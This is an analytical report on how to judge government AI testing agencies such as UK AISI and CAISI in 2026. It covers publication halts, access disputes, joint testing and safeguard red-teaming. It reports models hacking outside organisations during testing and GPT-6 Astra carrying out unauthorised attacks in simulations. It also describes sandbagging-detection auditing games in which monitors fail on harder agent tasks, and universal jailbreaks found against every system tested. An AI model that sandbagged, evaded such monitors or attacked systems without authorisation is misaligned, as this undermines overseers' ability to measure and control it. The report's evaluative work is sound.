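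A government would care most about whether developers adopt a finding, but this is hard to trace. UK AISI suggests that developers add the question-rephrasing trick to their standing instructions to models, and a company could do so without telling anyone. Developers can also adopt a method before researchers test it. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training before Maiwald and colleagues measured how well this works.

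Research also takes staff time. If an agency has 4,000 staff-days a year for testing, four people who each spend 100 days on a paper use a tenth of them. Some papers are worth that time. UK AISI's study of token budgets changed how it tests models, and the propensity team used HiBayES, a statistics package that the institute had released for evaluations in general. The sycophancy paper's benefit to routine testing is less obvious, particularly since Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, described the institute's new name as a sign of a clearer and more focused remit.

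The usual reply is that publishing helps an agency recruit and keep specialists, which is plausible. A scientist who spends three years on secret tests has little to show the next employer, and one with a university post needs publications to keep it. The number of UK AISI authors who also work at Oxford fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect, since those people might have joined anyway for access to unreleased models. Even if publishing does help, that is a reason to let staff publish, not to treat the number of papers as a measure of how well they test. Author lists do let an observer check from year to year whether the people who designed the experiments still work there.

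## What can outputs tell us when an agency may not publish or is refused access?

Reports, software and papers show what an agency can do only while it is free to produce them. In 2026 both leading agencies lost some of that freedom. The American government told its testing centre to stop publishing assessments of models, and American developers withheld new models from UK AISI for part of the autumn. In both cases the public record shrank for reasons that had little to do with how well the staff could test models.

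### The American centre goes quiet

At the start of May 2026, outsiders could still judge the American centre, then called CAISI, by its published tests of models. It had reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, and on 1 May it published an evaluation of a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That month it also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department then removed the section of its website describing those agreements and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, gave no explanation.

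President Trump's executive order of 2 June on voluntary testing also called for a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). National security was the only reason given in the press accounts, and nobody in government seems to have given a more specific one in public.

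Members of both parties objected to the publishing halt. In a letter dated 26 June and released on 30 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that the NSA should have a leading role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to ask the commerce secretary for the specific justification for the halt and the missing web page, and for an explanation of why the centre had lost two directors since April. The White House had removed the first, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and the second resigned in July.

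Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was only partial. In July, more than a month after the reported order, NIST's website carried the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. Khanna complained, citing press reports, that the newest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study both and to publish where appropriate. Officials seem to have allowed guidance on methods and some results on Chinese models to be released, but no assessment devoted to a new American model is known to have been published.

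The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in August, and the document might have shown who now tests what. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus saw them and gave his article, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the subtitle "Very partly". In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders don't know which models the government means to test, so they can't calculate what share of them it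 has tested.

By 8 November the centre, now CAISSI, had lost some staff and had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was standing in. ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that the administration would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

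The centre kept testing at least into the summer, two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July. It also seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models days before the government forced the model offline in June. If so, it had access to the right model at the right time, but its public record for June doesn't mention the work.

### UK AISI loses access and regains it

UK AISI, by contrast, was free to publish but couldn't get some of the models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier in September 2026, then launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to let American agencies test new models first.

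Kelly traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the framework documents. Officials gave two reasons for the request. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

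Securing American systems first justifies a delay only until the defenders have done their work, while a claim to go first because the companies are American could justify one indefinitely. The second reason is also puzzling, because only weeks earlier UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have already finished with that model, but outsiders can't check.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed that developers could again share models with the institute before release, though they were not obliged to. The next day the British AI minister told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working to keep the institute's access, and had talked to developers and American officials at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland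 and at the UN General Assembly in New York (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

Narayan said the models the institute was now evaluating included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so the statement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Better evidence came in November, when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe is the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption may have been longer, because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 and the White House hasn't made public when it first asked the companies to wait.

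### How much should silence count against an agency?

When an agency publishes nothing, that alone can't show whether it lacked skill, access or permission, but there is often other evidence, such as a news report of an order. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much that evidence matters.

Suppose an observer is 80% sure that an agency is competent. A competent agency that is free to publish has a 90% chance of producing at least one solid report in six months, and an incompetent one has a 20% chance. Six months pass without a report.

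- If the agency was certainly free to publish, the observer's confidence should fall to 33%: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8).
- If the government had certainly forbidden it to publish, both kinds of agency would be silent, and confidence should stay at 80%.
- If the observer thinks there was an even chance of such an order, confidence should fall to about 71%: (0.8 × 0.55) ÷ (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.9).

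The press report of the June order therefore did more to protect CAISI's reputation than anything CAISI published that summer. If the order had stayed secret, CAISI's silence would have looked like failure. News that a developer refused access protects an agency in the same way. An observer also needs to count separately the models that an agency requested but didn't get and those that it had but failed to test.

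A missing result can also have more than one plausible cause. UK AISI's pause in its riskiest hacking tests lasted through most of September 2026. If the institute published no hacking result for a model released that month, the developer might have refused access, or the institute might not have been ready to run the test safely. Only the second explanation would give some evidence about the institute's competence.

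An order not to publish protects an agency's reputation only for a while, because its old reports become weaker evidence of what it can do now. Specialists who can't publish may leave, and CAISI has lost staff and two directors. Tests also become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete UK AISI's hardest range, but both Astra models could. An agency whose last full public evaluation dates from spring has therefore shown that it could test the models available then, but not that it has kept up.

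### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some results to themselves. Attackers can learn which model to use and what to try from a report that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and the report is most harmful if it comes out before defenders have fixed the weakness. An intelligence agency can build harder tests than anyone else because it knows about flaws that are still secret, but it can't publish those tests. A rival state might also learn from detailed scores how far ahead American developers are. Budd acknowledged much of this while asking for publication, and listed the theft of technology and tampering with models' data by foreign states among the risks that the government can't ignore.

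One argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot correct a secret test. UK AISI published its finding that low token caps understate the newest models' abilities, so other testers could change their methods. An error like that could last for years inside a classified programme. Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues more broadly in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Taylor wants regular tests against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. The paper followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked outside organisations during testing.

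The security argument for not publishing is strong for working attack methods, private test questions and unfixed flaws. It is much weaker for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone, including the Chinese government, can already test. It is weakest for the propaganda tests, because knowing that a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line does not help an attacker.

UK AISI's Zero Energy report gave two American models' success rates, running times and costs, but left out details that would help someone repeat the attack. As long as Britain keeps publishing results like these, the American order hides how well CAISI tests more than it hides what the models can do.

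Sharing an unreleased model with an ally's testers carries its own risk, since copies and credentials can leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends building secure ways to give outsiders access and not letting security concerns hinder tests that matter for safety. This addresses the worry about leaks, but not a government's wish to see its own companies' models first.

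### Ways around a gap in the record

Four other kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap, and somebody can block each of them.

| Evidence | Can the developer block it? | Can the government block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of open-weight models | No | Yes, by forbidding publication |
| Mentions in system cards | Yes | Only by asking the developer |
| A list of tests without results | Partly, by refusing access | Yes |
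| Closed review by legislators or auditors | No | Yes, by withholding records |

In these cases, tests of open-weight models are the most useful outputs for judging an agency's skill. An agency that does badly on a model anyone can download can't blame the developer, and other testers can check its results on the same model. CAISI's public record relied heavily on these tests, which covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, then GLM-5.2, and then Kimi K3 after the halt. The tests don't show whether an agency can work fast, because the model is already public and there is no release deadline to meet.

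Open-weight models also show an agency roughly what frontier models could do a few months earlier. UK AISI's latest estimate was that they lag closed models by four to seven months, and Khanna quoted experts who thought Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.6 times as long (2^(4/5) and 2^(7/5)). An agency that could test only open-weight models would miss that difference, and it would not see a sudden jump in a new closed model when it happened.

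Even the estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on access. To measure the lag, an agency has to test the closed models too, preferably with their safeguards off, as the two agencies did for Kimi K3. If developers refused, the agency could buy access to the ordinary version, but its safeguards would block some of the hacking tasks. The closed model would then score too low, and the lag would look smaller than it is.

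System cards are harder for a government to control, because the developer writes them. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none credited to CAISI. The credits are strong evidence that UK AISI can find such flaws, since a company has no reason to invent flaws in its own product. Their absence is much weaker evidence that CAISI can't. CAISI may have measured what the models could do without looking for holes in their safeguards, reported through classified channels, or found nothing. The developer also decides whom to mention, and may have left CAISI out.

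Publishing a list of tests without results would take an agency little effort. After each release, it could name the model, the dates of testing, the subjects tested and the kind of access it had. RUSI wants developers, testers and policymakers to use the same terms for black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which would let readers compare lists from different countries. Attackers could not use such a list. Readers could use it to answer most questions about coverage, but not to judge the quality of the tests.

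An agency could also publish the results after a delay. If open-weight models catch up in about seven months, anyone can by then download a model with roughly the same abilities, so there is much less reason to hide the score. Specific unfixed flaws would still have to stay secret.

Of the four remedies, only closed review could directly show whether an agency lacks skill or permission, because the reviewers would see the unpublished tests. Legislators in Britain and the United States already oversee intelligence agencies behind closed doors. They, or auditors with security clearance, could choose a few past tests, have independent specialists repeat them and publish only the verdict. The public would have to trust the reviewers, and the reviewers would need technical help from outside the agency.

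The American government has shown little interest in review so far. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but a member of the minority party can't compel them, and ten weeks later the centre's assessments were still not public. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee worked on in late June, would write the centre's duties into law. Transformer expects that to give the centre some protection from political pressure. But the centre could still be ordered to keep quiet unless the law also required it to publish.

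### What a British power to demand access would change

In Britain the problem is access, and ministers have moved slowly towards a legal remedy. On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but said that developers were already giving the institute early access, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The September dispute made that reassurance less convincing. On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy and drinking water.

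The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. In a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as granting broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Both accounts may be right, since a broad clause can leave the details until later.

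On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. It warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to a model before its release. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

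UK AISI's test counts would be easier to interpret if it had a legal power to demand models before release. If developers could not legally refuse, a missing test would more often mean that the institute had run out of time, lacked the skill or chosen another priority, and it is fair to judge it on any of these. The law would also have to define which models it covers, giving outsiders an official set to compare the test counts with.

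The counts would also lose some meaning. At present, a developer may share a model early because it values the institute's work, so early sharing is mild evidence of quality. If sharing were compulsory, it would show only that the law required it. A reluctant developer might also hand over the model without the engineers' help or the special version that testers need. Depth would then matter even more.

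The clause may not cover testing before release. As Smith describes it, a developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or a data centre uses its model. That would normally happen after release, when the institute can buy access like any other customer. The institute might gain the right to a version with the safeguards off, but it wouldn't get access any earlier.

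Most leading developers are also American or Chinese, and the committee notes that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A company that disliked the law could release its models late in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies already delay or withhold 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, and blames regulation. If the law covered only models on sale in Britain, the institute's coverage rate would leave out withheld models. If developers released 20 models and kept two out of Britain, the institute could test the other 18 and report 100% coverage, though it would have tested only 90% of the models released.

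A British law wouldn't bind the White House either. Had one been in force in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from London and a request from Washington to do the opposite. They would probably have complied with their own government's request, leaving the same gap in the institute's count for that month.

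## Are the tests accurate, and do developers act on them?

An agency's outputs are evidence of competence only if its tests measure what they are supposed to measure and somebody benefits from the results. A law could give the agency more models to test, but it couldn't make the results accurate or make anyone use them. Accuracy matters first, because a developer that acts on a wrong result may end up worse off than one that got no result.

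### How ordinary laboratories show that they can measure

Laboratories that measure lead in water or drugs in blood also have to convince customers that their results are right. Many do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares their results with a value the laboratories haven't been told. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out the standard procedure for chemistry.

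The organiser can fix the true value in several ways. The easiest to understand is to start with a material that contains none of the substance and add a known amount. Each laboratory measures its sample by its usual method and reports by a deadline. The organiser then turns each result into a score:

- z = (x − xₐ) ÷ σₚ

Here x is the laboratory's result, xₐ is the assigned value (the organiser's best estimate of the truth) and σₚ is the typical error acceptable for the purpose. A buyer of scrap containing gold needs a smaller σₚ than someone surveying soil.

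Suppose an organiser adds lead to clean water until it contains 10 micrograms per litre, decides that a typical error of 0.5 is acceptable, and sends bottles to three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Reported result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | (10.4 − 10) ÷ 0.5 | +0.8 |
| B | 11.3 | (11.3 − 10) ÷ 0.5 | +2.6 |
| C | 8.1 | (8.1 − 10) ÷ 0.5 | −3.8 |

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* gives the usual way to interpret these scores, ignoring the plus or minus sign. A score of up to 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action. Laboratory A passes, B should monitor its method, and C needs to find out what went wrong. Even a good laboratory will score above 2 about one time in 20, so a single warning is weak evidence of a problem. *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing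 Program* describes a real scheme of this kind, which sent laboratories blood plasma containing known amounts of malaria drugs and scored their results over four rounds between 2010 and 2013.

The rules require laboratories to use their everyday method and forbid them to compare results with each other. Laboratories also can't correct or withdraw a result once they have submitted it, because the organiser wants to test the whole process, including the arithmetic and the reporting.

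Proficiency tests still overstate the performance of laboratories that know they are being tested. Thompson and colleagues regret that analysts feel pressure to excel in the test when they should be checking their routine work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* reports anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work to concentrate on the test samples. A blind test avoids this by disguising the sample as an ordinary job. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests for forensic laboratories, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* puts suitable difficulty at the top of its list of requirements, because a test that almost everyone passes or almost everyone fails can't separate the best laboratories from the worst.

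### Why nobody can send out a standard model

A test of a model's hacking ability can't be checked the way a lead test can, against a sample with a known amount added. The ability emerges from training, and the developer has to measure it by testing, just as an agency does. The best result so far shows only that the model can do at least that much.

In a few subjects, an agency can check its marking against physical results. UK AISI asks models to write instructions for laboratory experiments, and other models mark them out of ten. A mark below five means that an essential step is missing. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI checked the marks by having some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory. That is good practice, though it covered only a selection.

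For most tests, agencies have to rely on substitute checks of accuracy. Several agencies can test the same model and compare their results. Outsiders can compare an agency's results with those of developers and independent testers. Researchers can also plant a known trait in a model and see whether testers find it, which is the closest equivalent to checking a water lab by adding lead to a sample.

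### Three governments, one model, different scores

The international network of institutes has tried joint testing three times. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores. The tests included school maths problems and a reading exercise in which some questions have no answer.

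| Institute | School maths (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples of the maths problems and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by up to 6.5 points. The teams then shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two differences that a reader would not normally notice. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

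An organiser could score the maths results like a proficiency test. If it used the average of the three final results, 95.8, as the assigned value and accepted a typical error of two points, Singapore's first result would score (89.9 − 95.8) ÷ 2 = −2.95, just short of unacceptable.

The same method gives a misleading result on the reading exercise. The average there is 77.83, so the American result would score (82.7 − 77.83) ÷ 2 ≈ +2.4, a warning. The American team scored higher because it let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, the highest honest score is probably the most accurate, and scoring against the average would penalize the team that got the best performance from the model. Proficiency scoring for AI therefore needs an assigned value that doesn't come from the participants.

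The institutes accepted that models had become too good at the maths and reading tests for the scores to be much use in measuring ability. They wanted to learn how to test together. The exercise is little help in judging who was the better tester, but publishing Singapore's first score beside the corrected one was useful and honest.

### What the larger exercises taught

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise with other members, including Australia, to test whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Korea AISI's summary lists ten languages and some familiar difficulties: imperfect translations, personal judgement in grading, and the limits of automatic grading.

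The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States did not, although the exercise used an American version of the Cybench hacking tests. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of private information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked their verdicts. The two models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were too lenient in most languages.

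That is a serious error rate for any agency that lets models do its marking. An agent that is safe in 40% of cases could come out looking safe in 60%, depending on which way the mistakes fell. The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking automatic marks against human ones on a representative sample. (NAAIMES is the network's current abbreviation.)

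The UK led the hacking part. British, European and Australian teams tested two models, called E and F, on the same two sets of tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the teams first ran identical tests to make sure their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings. Most changes made little difference, and rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect. Results also varied a good deal by chance. On the easier set, each model solved roughly half of the 79 tasks in only some of its ten attempts, so a single attempt per task would have been an unreliable measure.

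The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the scores too low.

In the exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and Seah and colleagues concluded that the models had stopped benefiting before 1 million. UK AISI warned at the time that this might not hold for more capable models, and its July 2026 study of token limits found that it did not. Anyone who had applied the conclusion to later models would have underestimated what they could do.

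UK AISI's published accounts of the exercise also contradict each other. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made one of the two models worse. This was model F according to the summary, but model E according to the full report. Somebody probably swapped the labels, which has no practical consequence because both models are anonymous. But it shows that agencies make clerical mistakes, which is why chemists' schemes test the reporting as well as the measurement.

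These exercises were not proficiency tests, and the network never presented them as such. The teams knew which models they had, shared code and matched their settings in advance, all of which would count as collusion in a chemistry proficiency-testing scheme. The skill needed to take part also varied widely. Institutes that only translated tasks or read transcripts did useful work, but they didn't show that they could run the tests.

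The network's guide covers the simplest part of testing. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, uplift studies and tests of what models tend to do, which together include most of the tests governments care about. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will next work on further good practice, particularly for agents.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

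The British and American agencies had a better chance to make a comparison in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and the agencies published their findings a week later, before the weights were due to become public.

They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on two tests:

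| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (previous best open-weight model) | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, score | 32% | 24% | Higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks taken to the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

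The agencies produced the report quickly and were open about its limits. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, so outsiders can repeat that part.

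The report is a weak check on the agencies' accuracy, though, because it gives one joint set of numbers. If each agency had tested the model separately and published its own scores, as the three institutes did in 2024, readers could have seen how much two experienced teams' scores differed on a current model.

### Do outside testers get the same answers?

Besides its partial agreement with Irregular about GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's work allows a few other comparisons. In December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which it called similar to the trends METR had found in other fields. The results are similar partly because the institute had borrowed METR's method, so the comparison is a much better check on the institute's arithmetic and tasks than on whether the method measures the right thing.

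The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a more independent comparison. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate the lag at four to eight months. The institute's own tests on models released between January and September 2025, which it kept internal at the time, had put the lag in hacking at six to ten months. The ranges overlap, and the outside data covered more than hacking, so both estimates may be right.

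UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later narrowed the figure for hacking to between four and seven months. In a good example of an agency testing its own result, the institute checked the effect of its low token limit by rerunning the test at 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks, and the same closed models were still the nearest match. It also admitted an error in the other direction, since it had made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

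UK AISI also agrees with OpenAI in a sense, since it thinks its December 2026 network test supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. But OpenAI had already published the rating, so the institute knew which answer to expect. A comparison is more convincing when each side commits to its results before seeing the other's.

Testers can also agree because they made the same mistake. In the 2025 joint exercise, three teams used the same software, tasks and standard token limit. If the limit had been too low, all three would have got the same wrong answer. Readers can look for such mistakes only if testers describe what they did. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks testers to disclose the system they tested, its tools, the methods and resources they used to draw out its abilities, and how they checked the results.

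### Models with a planted trait

Researchers can give a model a trait and see whether testers detect it. Since the researchers know which models have the trait, the test has a right answer, as a test for lead in water does. UK AISI used this kind of exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

The Trends Report gives the institute's findings on detecting sandbagging in general terms. Researchers either told models to underperform or trained them to. The institute then tried monitors that read what a model writes and probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model working as an agent, both were less accurate. The monitors in particular had trouble telling deliberate failure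 from honest mistakes, which models make more often on difficult tasks. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in models trained to underperform than in models told to.

The results are discouraging because governments want to test large agents on difficult tasks. They are also some of the field's best evidence on accuracy, since the institute measured how often its own methods fail.

An outside organiser could turn this into a proficiency test for agencies. Suppose it sends an agency ten models, four of them with the trait planted, without saying how many. The agency flags five, and three of those have the trait. It has caught 75% of the planted models (3 ÷ 4) and wrongly flagged 33% of the others (2 ÷ 6). This is weak evidence of skill, because an agency that picked five models at random would catch at least three of the four about 26% of the time. Flagging exactly the right four would be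 much stronger evidence, because an agency picking four at random would have a 1 in 210 chance of doing so. The organiser would need either a very good performance or many more models to learn much.

An easier test could check consistency. The organiser would send the agency the same model twice, under different names and some weeks apart, and compare the scores. The scores should match within the margin of error, so nobody needs to know the model's true ability. The test would also be blind, as long as the agency believed both were ordinary jobs.

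A trait that researchers plant in a model may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises in training, whereas lead in a test bottle is the same as lead in a river. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had not caught any model sandbagging spontaneously during a test, so it had no natural cases to compare with the planted ones.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The clearest public evidence that government tests change what developers do came on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that UK AISI and CAISI had found in their products.

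CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but it kept working and demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product before release but attacked the released version, so customers were presumably exposed until the fix.

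From May 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them, continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams talked about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of the programs that detect harmful requests. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Breaking them completely took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

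Anthropic gave both agencies early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually. One jailbreak exposed a more basic weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A redesign takes more work than a patch, so it is better evidence that a finding was useful. But Anthropic doesn't report how many weaknesses the agencies found or how long the fixes took, and it mostly credits "government red-teamers" without separating the two agencies.

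These accounts come from companies that like to be seen cooperating with governments. The agencies' own statements add little. CAISI (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mainly credits the deep access the agency received. As with the credits in system cards, the reported flaws are credible, but the companies' praise for the partnership deserves more caution.

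The importance of some flaws is also uncertain. UK AISI could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and did not risk being banned. OpenAI notes that real attackers have neither advantage and would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. The fixes still have value because attackers may improve, but the number of flaws found is weak evidence of how much danger the agency removed.

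### Who made the safeguards stronger?

The Trends Report describes a test of safeguards in which UK AISI's experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to find one in the earlier model, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and a new attack for the later one.

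The later model's safeguards improved while the agencies were finding weaknesses and developers were fixing them. The institute attributes the improvement to companies adding layers of protection, including new training techniques and live monitoring, and putting more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. Government testing was part of that effort, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

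The figure also describes only two models, which the report doesn't name. If they came from different companies, the difference may reflect how much each company cares about safeguards rather than a change over time. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found much less progress on other subjects and in open-weight models, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models.

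The institute ruled out one alternative explanation, that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it withstood attacks (R² = 0.097). The strength of the defences depended mostly on how much the company had invested in them.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested in those two years, including the one that took seven hours to jailbreak. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert effort may therefore become a poor measure of safety, because an attacker with good software needs less expertise.

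### Has a government test ever delayed a release?

No public case shows a developer delaying or changing a release because of a government agency's test result, though several come close enough to be mistaken for one.

In June 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The government changed that release, but press reports such as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, gave general security concerns as the reason and cited no test result.

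CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model that month, days before the government forced the model offline. The timing suggests a connection, but no published test result supports one. If the test did prompt the decision, it would be the most consequential thing the American centre has done, though the centre can't claim credit for it.

On 28 September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, because of a risk of unauthorised behaviour. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, although UK AISI published its finding the same day that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In November Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest model, also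 to strengthen safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents this as the company's own decision.

No developer is confirmed to have delayed a release because of a government finding, but this shouldn't count heavily against the agencies. UK AISI has always left release decisions to developers, and a good early test might give the company time to fix a problem without a delay. A developer might also delay a release because of a finding and not say so publicly.

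### Working out what the agency added

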